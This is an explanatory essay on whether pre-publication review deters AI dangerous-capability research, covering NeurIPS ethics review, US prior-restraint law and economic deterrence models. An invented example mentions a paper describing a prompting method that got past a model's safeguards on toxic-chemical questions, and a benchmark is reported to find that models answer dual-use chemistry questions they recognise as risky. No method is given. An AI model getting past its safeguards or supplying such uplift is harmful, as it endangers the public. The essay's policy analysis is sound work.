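# Whether publication review deters research on dangerous AI capabilities

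## What is publication review, and what would count as deterring research?

Publication review is a check on finished work, before its release, that can clear, change, delay or bar its publication. The reviewer may be an employer, a conference or journal, a funder or a government. In artificial intelligence (AI), review most affects dangerous-capability research, which is work, often done for safety reasons, that builds, elicits or measures an AI system's ability to cause serious harm. Because researchers know that review is coming, it may also change which projects they begin. Whether it does is hard to establish empirically, because the projects that would settle the question may never have begun.

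Take an invented case:

Four researchers at an AI company spend eight months measuring how much a language model can help an untrained person make a toxic chemical. It helps more than anyone at the company expected, and the safeguards catch few of the requests. The team writes a paper that includes the result, the test questions and the prompting method that got past the safeguards. The company's review committee may refuse to let them publish it.

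The committee may well be right. The prompting method is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) applies it to AI papers. But the team has nothing public to show for eight months of work, and its members and the colleagues who hear about it will remember that when they choose their next projects.

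### Who can refuse, and what they can order

An employer usually has the most direct control over publication, because it owns the work and pays the author. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) quotes Google as saying that it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse. The factors Google lists include how the scale of the benefits compares with that of the downsides, how unique the work is and what options exist for mitigation.

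A conference or journal controls only what it publishes, and a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere or post it online. Biologists have argued about this power for longer than AI researchers have. Hagendorff recounts that a paper on the synthesis of poliovirus raised fears of bioterrorism, and that such cases led to demands that editors reject or modify papers whose potential harm outweighs their benefit. In life-science policy, "dual-use research of concern" is the term for legitimate research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

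A funder can reserve the right to review publications as a condition of a grant, or decline to renew the grant. A government can legally restrict what everyone in its territory publishes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two American precedents: the Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government prohibit publication of patent applications with national security implications.

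Governments can also withhold findings by researchers they employ. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews. The halt appears to cover reports on particular models, and not quite all of those. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to ask why someone had blocked the reports, cited a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI and had "stopped publishing its research", according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), but on 24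 November its parent institute asked for public comment on a draft about testing methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI, and uplift is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows.) The order is a borderline case of review because it applies to a whole class of documents. The most important detail for deterrence is that, according to Gizmodo, the centre was expected to go on evaluating models internally, so officials can stop publication without stopping research.

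A reviewer can do more than approve or reject a paper. Whittlestone and Ovadya split any release decision into content, timing and distribution, and the intermediate outcomes fall under these headings. The committee could clear the invented paper as it stands or bar it. It could also redact the prompting method but allow the result to be published, delay the paper until the company has repaired the safeguards, or restrict circulation to people it has vetted. Restricting circulation while also releasing a public summary is called tiered access.

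Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four disclosure levels: public, public with redactions, controlled access, and delayed release. None is an outright ban on publication. Even under delayed release, researchers would immediately disclose that the work exists and why it is being withheld. A named committee with at least one member from outside the study would make the decision. Outsiders could contest it before a second committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. Each committee decision would need a re-evaluation date or condition, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that a delay "until risks reduce" lasts forever.

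These outcomes affect researchers' careers very differently. A team keeps most of the credit for a redacted paper but gets no credit outside the company for a barred one. A figure for "papers affected by review" that combines the two gives little information about incentives.

Authors also withhold material without being asked. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how public posts come to be cited in AI search results, and manipulators could use its methods. Its authors published the measurements, reasoning that defenders need them and that a commercial market for the manipulation already exists, but withheld their templates for generating content. This kind of restraint could occur without any review, so counting it as an effect of review would be a mistake.

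### Before the research or after it

Publication review is an ex post control, meaning that it applies to the release of research that has already been done. An ex ante control applies before the research starts and determines whether or how anyone may do it. A familiar ex ante control is the institutional review board, which examines proposals for studies on human subjects. Scher's catalogue of ways to verify an international halt on advanced AI research lists advance review of research plans and pre-publication review of results as separate mechanisms.

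Publication review takes place after the research is done, so it can change which projects researchers choose only if they anticipate it. When a committee bars a paper, the team loses months of work, and the record shows the barred paper but not the projects that other people quietly dropped because of it. If a board instead rejects a research plan, the team loses only a proposal, and there is a record of the project that did not happen.

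Doing all the checking at the start of a project would not work well, because nobody knows enough at that point. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that much AI research develops general capabilities with many uses, and Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The invented team, for example, could not have told a board whether the model was dangerous, because the purpose of the project was to find out.

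Some people want research controls to deter research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that states could begin to restrict dangerous AI research through its publication and funding, reasoning that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Under a much harsher rule that made frontier AI research a crime, Scher expects effort to fall to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. The figure should not be applied to publication review, because the threat of prison for doing research is very different from the threat of a committee delaying a paper.

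### Withholding a paper and withholding a model

Press reports about AI that is "too dangerous to release" are often about models. Publishing a paper tells people what researchers found, while releasing a model lets people use or download it, and a company can do one without the other. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a document setting out a model's capabilities, for Claude Mythos, but at first only a limited group of companies and organisations could use the model. Forrest, in *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, describes it as too powerful for public release. CAISI's halted reports are the reverse case, because companies continue to release models while the government's findings about them remain unpublished.

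Other decisions in 2026 also concerned the release of models rather than the publication of papers. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said in Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Later in the year Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its chief executive wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The White House has asked American laboratories to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it does not plan to publish, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. None of this shows that anyone has suppressed a paper. The people affected also differ, since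 a company loses sales when it withholds a model, while researchers are denied credit when their paper is barred.

The distinction is less clear when the model is itself the research output. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes Grover, a system that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so that others could learn to guard against it. The team published the paper with the code for building the model, but for some months gave the larger trained model only to researchers who requested it. A reviewer of such a project faces several release decisions and could approve releasing the paper but not the model.

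### Why anyone measures dangerous capabilities, and why they want to publish

Navaie explains why a person worried about dangerous AI would spend eight months eliciting dangerous behavior from it. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, but safety research has to show that a system will not do certain things even when someone pushes it to. A good average score is poor evidence for that. If a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, someone has to look for the failures in the other 0.1%.

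DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI, is an example of what such a search can find. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it and found them about 50% accurate, with the best near 67%. The more useful finding, about safeguards, was that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. A developer could act on that, and would be unlikely to learn it from a test with only harmless or openly harmful questions.

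The most obvious motive for publishing is credit. Papers get researchers hired, and Hagendorff includes gains in reputation in what authors must weigh against the risk of misuse. Publishing also lets others replicate results, though practice falls well short of that ideal. In a pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share of papers that do could be as high as about 28%. Publication evidently does not guarantee that anyone checks a result, but when a reviewer bars a paper, only people the reviewer gives access to can check it.

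A paper can also warn defenders about a weakness while there is time to act, which Shevlane and Dafoe call sounding the alarm. Senator Ted Budd made a related case for CAISI's reports in a letter to two White House officials, arguing that open findings help later researchers and model testing more broadly (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his office). Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosure often favours the defence in computer security because a programmer can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. But they suspect that openness has weaker security benefits in AI, where an effective fix may be costly or may not exist. A reviewer who holds back a paper about an unfixable weakness may therefore be acting on a legitimate security concern rather than timidity or self-interest.

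### Deterrence, chilling and displacement

Deterrence here means that someone drops, changes or never starts a project because of a rule. The term is neutral and includes outcomes the committee would welcome. For example, the committee might bar the invented paper, and a colleague who had planned to turn the prompting method into an automatic attack tool might then give up the idea, correctly expecting the same treatment.

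A chilling effect is deterrence of work that the rule would have allowed or was not meant to stop. Another colleague had planned to test whether models refuse dangerous chemistry questions in languages other than English. The committee would have cleared the paper, but she does not know that. She has heard what happened to the eight-month project, so she works on something safer for her career.

Displacement is work that continues but moves to another topic, employer, country or outlet. For example, one of the original four resigns and runs the follow-up study at a university with no review committee. Data from the company alone would not distinguish his project from an abandoned one, but a count across the field would still include it. The only possible loss to the field is his access to the company's unreleased models, which may have been what made the study worth doing.

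### What a low number of barred papers can mean

The obvious way to find out whether review deters research is to ask how many papers reviewers bar. If the answer is "hardly any", it is tempting to conclude that researchers have little to fear and that review changes little. The inference fails. Let *N* be the number of projects that researchers would have carried out with no review in place, *d* the share that the prospect of review deters, and *r* the share of submitted papers that the reviewer bars. If every project that goes ahead ends in a submission, the number of barred papers is

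*B* = *N*(1 − *d*)*r*.

The reviewer can count *B* and the submissions, *N*(1 − *d*), but nobody has a count of *N*. Fifty submissions and one refusal could come from fifty intended projects with no deterrence, or from a hundred with half deterred.

Worse, *r* depends on *d*, because researchers who expect a refusal are the most likely to stay away. Suppose researchers want to carry out 100 projects. A lenient reviewer would bar one of the resulting papers, and a strict reviewer would bar 20. The pattern does not depend on these invented numbers.

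| Situation | Papers submitted | Papers barred | Refusal rate | Harmless projects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer, nobody deterred | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| Strict reviewer, nobody deterred | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| Strict reviewer, 19 of the 20 doomed projects never start | 81 | 1 | 1.2% | 0 |
| The same, and 30 other authors take fright | 51 | 1 | 2% | 30 |

Three of the four situations produce a single barred paper. In one of them review changes nothing, in another it deters only the work it was meant to deter, and in the third it also deters 30 projects that the reviewer would have cleared. The refusal rate is nearly the same in all three. It differs noticeably only when nobody anticipates a strict reviewer, and that situation is unlikely to last because people learn what to expect. Refusal rates at AI conferences are ambiguous in the same way. Authors can also cut material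 from a paper before they submit it, and the records then show a clearance even though review deterred them from publishing that material.

The number of refusals therefore cannot show whether review deters research, and other evidence has to settle three questions. The first is whether researchers change their projects, compared with what they would have done without the rule. We can use theory to work out how much the risk of a blocked paper should matter to a researcher, given what she stands to lose and her alternatives, but we have to observe what she actually does.

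Whether review deters research may also depend on whose projects are considered. A professor whose paper is rejected by one journal can take it elsewhere more easily than a company employee whose employer has barred publication. A doctoral student who needs publications to get a job has more to lose than a government evaluator whose salary doesn't depend on publishing. An average across all these researchers could hide a large effect on a few.

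The last question is whether the lost work was valuable. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is useful here because it covers what defenders would have known without the paper, whether a workable defence exists, and how easily attackers could have got the same knowledge themselves. By that standard, the attack tool that the first colleague abandoned is probably no loss, but the test of refusals in other languages might have exposed a fault that nobody suspected and a developer could have repaired.

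## How often do conferences and governments stop AI papers?

AI conferences have rarely rejected papers on ethical grounds, judging by figures from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most prestigious. NeurIPS rejected four papers for ethical reasons in 2020, when it accepted about 1,900, and one in 2021, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work. The American government could in principle stop a paper from appearing anywhere in the country, but it would first have to overcome a strong constitutional presumption in favour of publication.

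### How ethics review works at NeurIPS

NeurIPS began ethics review in 2020, after critics on Twitter attacked some papers from the previous year's conference, including one on generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. The organisers appointed an ethics advisor and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for reasons such as an undue risk of harm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021).

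The 2026 process, which NeurIPS (2026) describes in a call for ethics reviewers, has four steps:

1. Ordinary reviewers judge the paper's technical merit and also read it against the conference's code of ethics. If something worries them, the programme committee can flag the paper.
2. Ethics reviewers, who take up to five papers each, write a second review. They consider whether the flagged concern is valid, whether the first reviewers missed anything, and whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk. Under guidelines that NeurIPS wrote for them, a paper does not have to remove the risk completely.
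3. The authors see the ethics reviews, without the reviewers' names, and can respond.
4. The programme committee decides whether to accept the paper. The ethics reviewers only advise, and they can recommend changes for the authors to make in revision.

The committee may reject a paper that has "grossly violated" the code, but NeurIPS expects this only "in rare situations". In past cases, the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The call gives no count of those cases, and the figures for 2020 and 2021 may not match current practice. Outsiders would also struggle to count the papers that reviewers flag, because NeurIPS does not label them publicly and authors choose whether to release an accepted paper's ethics review.

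The four rejected papers equal about 0.2% of the number accepted in 2020, but nearly a third of the 13 that went through ethics review that year. The organisers sent a paper to ethics review only if it was likely to be accepted, so the four would probably have been published otherwise. For a researcher who expects reviewers to flag her paper, four in 13 is the more relevant figure, although 13 papers are too few to give a reliable rate.

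In 2021 the organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and let them examine any flagged paper, regardless of its technical quality. The organisers rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight others on condition that the authors made changes. They rejected nearly 7,000 for academic reasons. NAACL, a language-processing conference, accepted seven papers conditionally that year. Most of those authors had to clarify matters such as how they had obtained approval for research on human subjects, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*.

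Authors often post a paper online before a conference has decided whether to accept it, and Shevlane reports that conferences generally tolerate this. A rejection denies them a credential. Advertisements for research jobs often ask for first-author papers at NeurIPS or a similar conference, and some companies consider publications when deciding promotions.

### Why the organisers seldom reject

The people who have run ethics review at NeurIPS describe it as a way to educate researchers. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that ethics review began as a step towards greater ethical awareness among authors and reviewers.

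Shevlane doubts that the organisers could have rejected many more papers even if they had wanted to. They can only accept or reject, and the field has no agreed method for deciding how much risk is too much. A standard based on risk might also exclude the papers that the conference most wants. Shevlane asked a safety researcher whether the most dangerous papers are often the best ones, because they add most to what AI systems can do, and the researcher roughly agreed. For example, OpenAI delayed its paper on the language model GPT-3 because it feared speeding up progress in AI capabilities, and NeurIPS later gave that paper a Best Paper award.

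Ethics reviewers came to focus on problems that authors could fix. One paper in 2021 presented a method for identifying people from the way they play chess and implied that it would also work on other behaviour. After two ethics reviews, the programme chairs asked for a discussion of the dangers of identifying individuals. The authors added a section arguing that researchers should study such methods in a harmless setting first, and NeurIPS accepted the paper without changes to the method. In another case, researchers had used brain scans from monkeys to improve an image-recognition system, and the ethics reviewers asked for more detail on how the monkeys had been treated.

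These examples make the low rejection count harder to interpret. If reviewers mostly ask whether authors have discussed the risks properly, we can infer little from a low count about how they would treat a paper that was dangerous to publish. Shevlane's evidence, from interviews and the reviews of 14 papers, predates the release of ChatGPT, and reviewers may have become stricter about misuse since then.

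Shevlane contrasts NeurIPS with a scheme that was meant to keep results out of circulation. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and several colleagues feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb, so they agreed to send new papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date of receipt and hold the papers back. Authors could use the date to prove who had made a discovery first, and so keep some of the credit they normally get from publishing. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*.

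ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by conferences on language processing, also discourages reviewers from flagging too much. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require reviewers to justify each flag and warn that excessive flagging might hold up valuable research. Its separate *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the field's current norms. That definition could help researchers who study dangerous capabilities, because such work falls within the norms once enough people publish it. It could equally let the whole field drift towards riskier publications without anyone raising a flag.

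Some critics think conferences act too late. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) calls their requirements worthwhile but objects that they apply only at the end of a project, after researchers have settled on their data and models. It proposes a board that would begin the discussion early on.

### What authors leave out

Alongside ethics review, NeurIPS asked authors in 2020 to add a statement about their work's broader impact on society. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal told him that authors wanted to avoid "anything that could possibly annoy the reviewers", so they kept to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Khal did not think they chose these subjects by weighing the costs and benefits of their research. Other interviewees worried that company lawyers and public relations staff would also vet the statements.

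Under the 2020 rules, a poor impact statement could not get a paper rejected, and a good one could help save a paper that raised ethical concerns. Authors were apparently still cautious. If Khal is right, they worried that a statement that irritated a reviewer might lead the reviewer to judge the rest of the paper more harshly.

Shevlane also found a case in which the change is visible in the text. Researchers who submitted a paper to ICLR 2022, another large AI conference, wrote that their work was relevant to artificial general intelligence, which "might go out of human control". A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked them to address the implications of their own paper more carefully. The researchers deleted the concern and wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

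This is evidence of a chilling effect on what authors write, but it comes from a handful of interviews and one revised paper. Nobody in these examples gave up a research project. Deleting two sentences is also a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning months of work, so authors who make such cuts may never consider dropping a project.

### What researchers thought of review in 2019

Many machine-learning researchers supported a form of review before NeurIPS introduced its own. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019. The researchers emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. The question on review received 373 responses.

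The survey asked respondents how far they agreed that "machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review", taking into account costs such as researchers' time. 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat), about a third disagreed, and 6% did not know.

The survey used a mild definition of review: a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The lead and senior authors had to take part in the discussion, which had to last at least an hour and be able to lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research. The definition did not require giving outsiders a say, so a researcher could support this kind of review and still object to a committee that can bar her paper.

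Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or who wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support review. This suggests that the people most exposed to publication review may be among the least hostile to it. But the question was about what institutions should do, and a researcher can support a rule that also deters her from a project. The answers are seven years old, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics.

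### The 2026 rule on sanctioned institutions

A conference can also turn a paper away because of who wrote it. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a handbook under which it would not review or publish papers from institutions subject to American sanctions, whatever the papers' content. The Wire China reported that the handbook linked to a broad government database that includes dozens of Chinese organisations, so the rule appeared to shut out companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, along with their collaborators.

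NeurIPS withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. It said it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers. By then, Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott and cancelled funding for researchers who wanted to attend. One of them, the China Association for Science and Technology, kept to its position after the apology and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists' work.

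The rule was gone before the May submission deadline, so NeurIPS could not have rejected a finished paper under it. Even so, a Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing at earlier conferences told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" in China and damage their careers. Another researcher was still undecided, partly because his collaborators worked in different regions and institutions.

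These two anonymous accounts date from a few weeks after the event and don't show how many papers NeurIPS lost. They also can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the Chinese response, which by then was probably the larger deterrent. Researchers who avoid NeurIPS will most likely submit the same work elsewhere rather than drop it. Chinese scientific bodies had already approached the organisers of domestic conferences about how to make them more competitive.

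### What the American government can do

A court order against publication is much more powerful than a rejection, because the authors cannot send the paper elsewhere. American lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on a communication before it takes place. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this doctrine would apply to AI research.

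The Supreme Court established the presumption against blocking publication in advance in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. Forty years later, in the Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study, and lost. The government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, not just raise a concern for national security. The case also showed that classifying a document does not by itself stop a newspaper from printing it, since the government still had to ask a court for an order.

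In 1979, at the US government's request, a district court blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter that revealed the sources, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The decision therefore does not bind other courts, and Mark and Scher can cite no other case that squarely tests secrecy rules for nuclear research against the First Amendment.

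Export controls have raised the same constitutional problem. A researcher named Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Arms export law then required a licence to export such software, and he argued that this kept him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or publishing it. In 1996 a district court agreed that the licensing rule restrained his speech. An appeals court later distinguished code that communicates ideas to people from code that only instructs a machine, but the case ended without a binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models, which engineers read and discuss, but not the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. On that view, a government could restrict the export of a model more easily than that of a paper explaining how to build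 it.

Mark and Scher also consider a plan to classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. Congress would give certain agencies the power to declare kinds of AI research secret, including work done outside government. Anyone who published such research would face penalties similar to those for publishing other classified information. Both want to restrict dangerous AI, and they call the policy sound but don't say it should be a priority.

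The case for secrecy is that withholding a single result can matter a great deal. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Their programme might have gone differently if they had read the American result.

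Congress would have to pass a law to adopt the plan, because executive agencies could not do so on their own authority. The First Amendment strongly protects university research. It probably gives company research some protection too, though courts may treat that as a less protected kind of speech. To block a particular paper, the government would also have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought this would be difficult because nobody had demonstrated AI causing destruction on anything like the scale of a nuclear weapon. The evidence could be stronger by the time a case reached court.

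Punishing authors after publication would also be awkward, because a prosecutor may have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that someone leaked one. Officials often prefer to deal with leaks through administrative penalties, and prosecutions over nuclear secrets have been especially rare. Even so, a researcher who was unsure whether her project counted as classified would be risking a criminal charge, and she might well drop it without checking how often the government prosecutes.

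Controls on releasing models would be easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system if it has clear standards and quick decisions, allows developers to appeal to a judge, and requires the government to justify each refusal.

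## Why would the risk of a blocked paper change what a researcher works on?

A small risk that a paper will be blocked can lead a researcher to drop the project if she has another one that is almost as good. The risk needed to make her switch is smaller when the two projects are closer in value, and when she would keep less of the first project's value if a reviewer blocked the paper.

### A choice between two projects

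Suppose a researcher is choosing between a dangerous-capability project, A, and the best other project open to her. A is worth *V* to her if she publishes the results and *W* if a reviewer bars the paper. It costs her *c* in time and effort in both cases, and she puts the chance of a refusal at *q*. The other project is worth *B* after its own costs, and no reviewer would object to it. If she wants the highest expected value, she chooses A when

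(1 − *q*)*V* + *qW* − *c* ≥ *B*.

Solving for *q* gives the highest risk of refusal that she will accept:

*q*\* = (*V* − *c* − *B*) / (*V* − *W*).

The top of the fraction is A's advantage over the other project when there is no review, and the bottom is how much the researcher loses if reviewers refuse her paper.

Let *V* = 10, *c* = 4, *B* = 5 and *W* = 2, in arbitrary units. Without review, A is worth *V* − *c* = 6 to the researcher, one more than the alternative. A refusal would reduce that by *V* − *W* = 8, so she accepts a risk of refusal of at most one in eight.

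| Case | Highest risk she accepts |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 12.5% |
| A barred paper is worth more to her (*W* = 6) | 25% |
| The reviewer redacts the paper instead of barring it, which leaves it worth 8 (*W* = 8) | 50% |
| The alternative is nearly as good (*W* = 2, *B* = 5.9) | 1.25% |

If *W* were 9 or more, she would choose A even if she were certain the paper would be blocked, because A would still be worth at least as much to her as the other project.

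In the last row of the table, a risk of one in eighty is enough to change her mind. This may be common, since many researchers have several ideas of similar merit and time for only one. She loses very little by switching, because A was only 0.1 better. Other people may lose much more, such as a developer who would have used the paper to repair a safeguard. *V* leaves out that loss because it measures what the paper is worth to its author, and the developer does not pay her for it.

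Researchers have different alternatives, so the same risk will put off some and not others. Imagine 100 researchers who could all do A, with alternatives whose values are spread evenly between 4 and 8. Without review, A is worth 6, so the 50 with alternatives worth less than that choose it. If reviewers bar 5% of papers, A's value falls to 5.6 and only 40 choose it. Reviewers then bar two of the 40 papers, but another ten projects never start. If the alternatives ranged from 0 to 12 instead, the same risk would put off only three or four of the original 50. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many researchers are nearly indifferent between A and their alternative, and nobody knows that number for AI safety.

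### When reviewers bar only alarming results

Reviewers who worry about misuse look for alarming results, and in dangerous-capability research those results are often what makes a paper worth publishing. These reviewers are therefore more likely to block an important paper than a dull one, though the discussion so far has assumed that both are equally likely to be blocked.

Suppose that half of all such projects produce an alarming finding worth 16 to the author, and half produce a reassuring one worth 4. The average is still 10, and the researcher cannot tell in advance which she will get. The reviewer clears every reassuring paper and bars a share *r* of the alarming ones. With *W* = 2 and *c* = 4 as before, A is now worth

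½[16(1 − *r*) + 2*r*] + ½(4) − 4 = 6 − 7*r*.

She chooses A over an alternative worth 5 only if *r* is at most one in seven. Only half the projects produce alarming findings, so the highest overall refusal rate she will accept is one in fourteen, or about 7.1%, compared with 12.5% when refusals were unrelated to the result.

The threshold falls because she now loses 14 from each refusal instead of 8. The papers refused are the ones that would have helped her career most. A reviewer who refuses few papers can therefore deter more research than the overall refusal rate suggests. This is another reason not to infer much from the low rejection rate at NeurIPS.

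Selective review also makes some projects less attractive than others. A researcher who expects review to block her best results has reason to prefer a project with modest, predictable ones. For example, she might measure how often a model refuses a standard list of questions rather than start an open-ended search for questions nobody has thought to ask.

### A model of firms that need permission

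Economists have studied a similar problem for companies whose inventions may turn out to be harmful. Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011), in *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, use the example of a biotechnology firm that could go on selling traditional seeds or try to develop genetically modified ones. Their model of authorisation runs in this order:

1. A public agency commits itself to a rule for authorising new products.
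2. The firm decides how much to invest in research, without knowing whether a successful invention would be beneficial or harmful.
3. If the research succeeds, the firm learns which it is and asks for permission to sell the product.
4. The agency investigates. It either finds decisive evidence about the product's effects or finds nothing useful, and then permits or refuses the sale.

A firm that the agency refuses goes back to its old product and earns nothing from its research.

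Immordino and colleagues call authorisation an "ex ante" measure because it comes before anyone uses the invention. But it comes after the research, so in the sense used here it is an ex post control, like publication review.

They distinguish two ways a policy changes what the firm does. Average deterrence means the firm does less research because it expects to earn less from whatever it discovers. Marginal deterrence means a firm that has already made a discovery puts it to a less harmful use. In the invented chemistry example, average deterrence would stop the team from starting the eight-month project, while marginal deterrence would lead the team to do the project but leave the prompting method out of the paper. A reviewer who worries about misuse will usually want marginal deterrence but may cause average deterrence as well.

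The agency's rule for doubtful cases matters a great deal. Under lenient authorisation, it permits anything that it has not shown to be harmful. Under strict authorisation, it permits only what it has shown to be beneficial. Let β be the probability that an invention is harmful, and *p* the probability that the agency finds decisive evidence. The cost of research in the model rises with the square of effort, which makes the firm's best level of effort proportional to its chance of getting permission. Compared with its effort under no regulation, the firm's effort is

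- 1 − β*p* under the lenient rule
- (1 − β)*p* under the strict rule.

If β = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7, these come to 0.86 and 0.56. Out of every 100 successful inventions, 20 are harmful. The lenient agency refuses 14 of those and lets the other six through. The strict agency refuses all 20, but it also refuses 24 harmless inventions because it cannot find proof that they are harmless, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

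Under the strict rule, about 39% as many harmless inventions reach the market as with no regulation, because the firm does 56% as much research and the agency then approves 70% of the harmless results. Someone who looked only at the agency's decisions would see the 30% it wrongly refused but not the inventions lost because the firm did less research.

The gap in effort between the two rules widens as evidence becomes scarcer. If the agency finds decisive evidence only 30% of the time, effort is 0.94 under the lenient rule and 0.24 under the strict one. Publication review is probably closer to this case of scarce evidence, because it is very hard to show in advance that nobody will misuse a paper. A company's instruction to "withhold if in doubt" could therefore affect research much more than the committee's skill at judging papers.

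Perfect evidence would not remove the problem either. If *p* = 1, the two rules are identical and effort is still only 0.8. The agency then makes no mistakes, but even an infallible reviewer can have a chilling effect, because the firm has to decide on its research before it knows what it will find. The prospect of refusal for harmful inventions therefore also discourages work that would have produced harmless ones.

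The strict rule is sometimes better than the lenient one. Immordino and colleagues find that regulation should become stricter as harm becomes more likely, and that strict authorisation can be the best policy when harm is likely enough and fines cannot exceed the firm's profits. The scale of the harm also matters. If we use the figures above and assume that a beneficial invention is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, the paper's equations imply that the strict rule is better only when a harmful invention does more than about five times as much damage as a beneficial one does good. A safeguard bypass that helped someone make a chemical weapon could easily exceed that ratio, but a list of questions that models answer too freely might not.

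A 1978 study by Grabowski and colleagues, cited as evidence that regulation can reduce innovation, compared drug development in the United States and Britain. Between 1960–61 and 1967–70, the number of new drugs introduced per dollar of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that tighter American regulation after 1962 contributed to the slowdown. But regulators also demanded longer and more expensive trials, which raised the cost of research whether or not the drug was approved. Publication review adds little to the cost of a project, so a comparable fall in AI research would be surprising.

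### Where a scientist differs from a firm

A firm in this model gets nothing from an invention it cannot sell, but a scientist whose paper is barred keeps her new skills and perhaps the respect of colleagues who saw the result. In the notation of the first model, *W* is above zero for her, which makes her harder to deter than the firm. If a conference rather than her employer refuses the paper, *W* may be close to *V*, because she can still release it elsewhere.

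Other differences make a scientist easier to deter than a firm. A firm can make money from an invention while keeping secret how it works, but scientists get much of their credit by disclosing what they find. A large firm can also spread its risk over dozens of projects, while a doctoral student may have one or two before she applies for a job.

The firm can reduce its research by 14% in response to a 14% chance of refusal. An individual researcher more often has to choose between two projects, so a small increase in risk may have no effect until the risk passes her threshold, when she drops the whole project. Research across a field should therefore change smoothly even though individual researchers change course abruptly.

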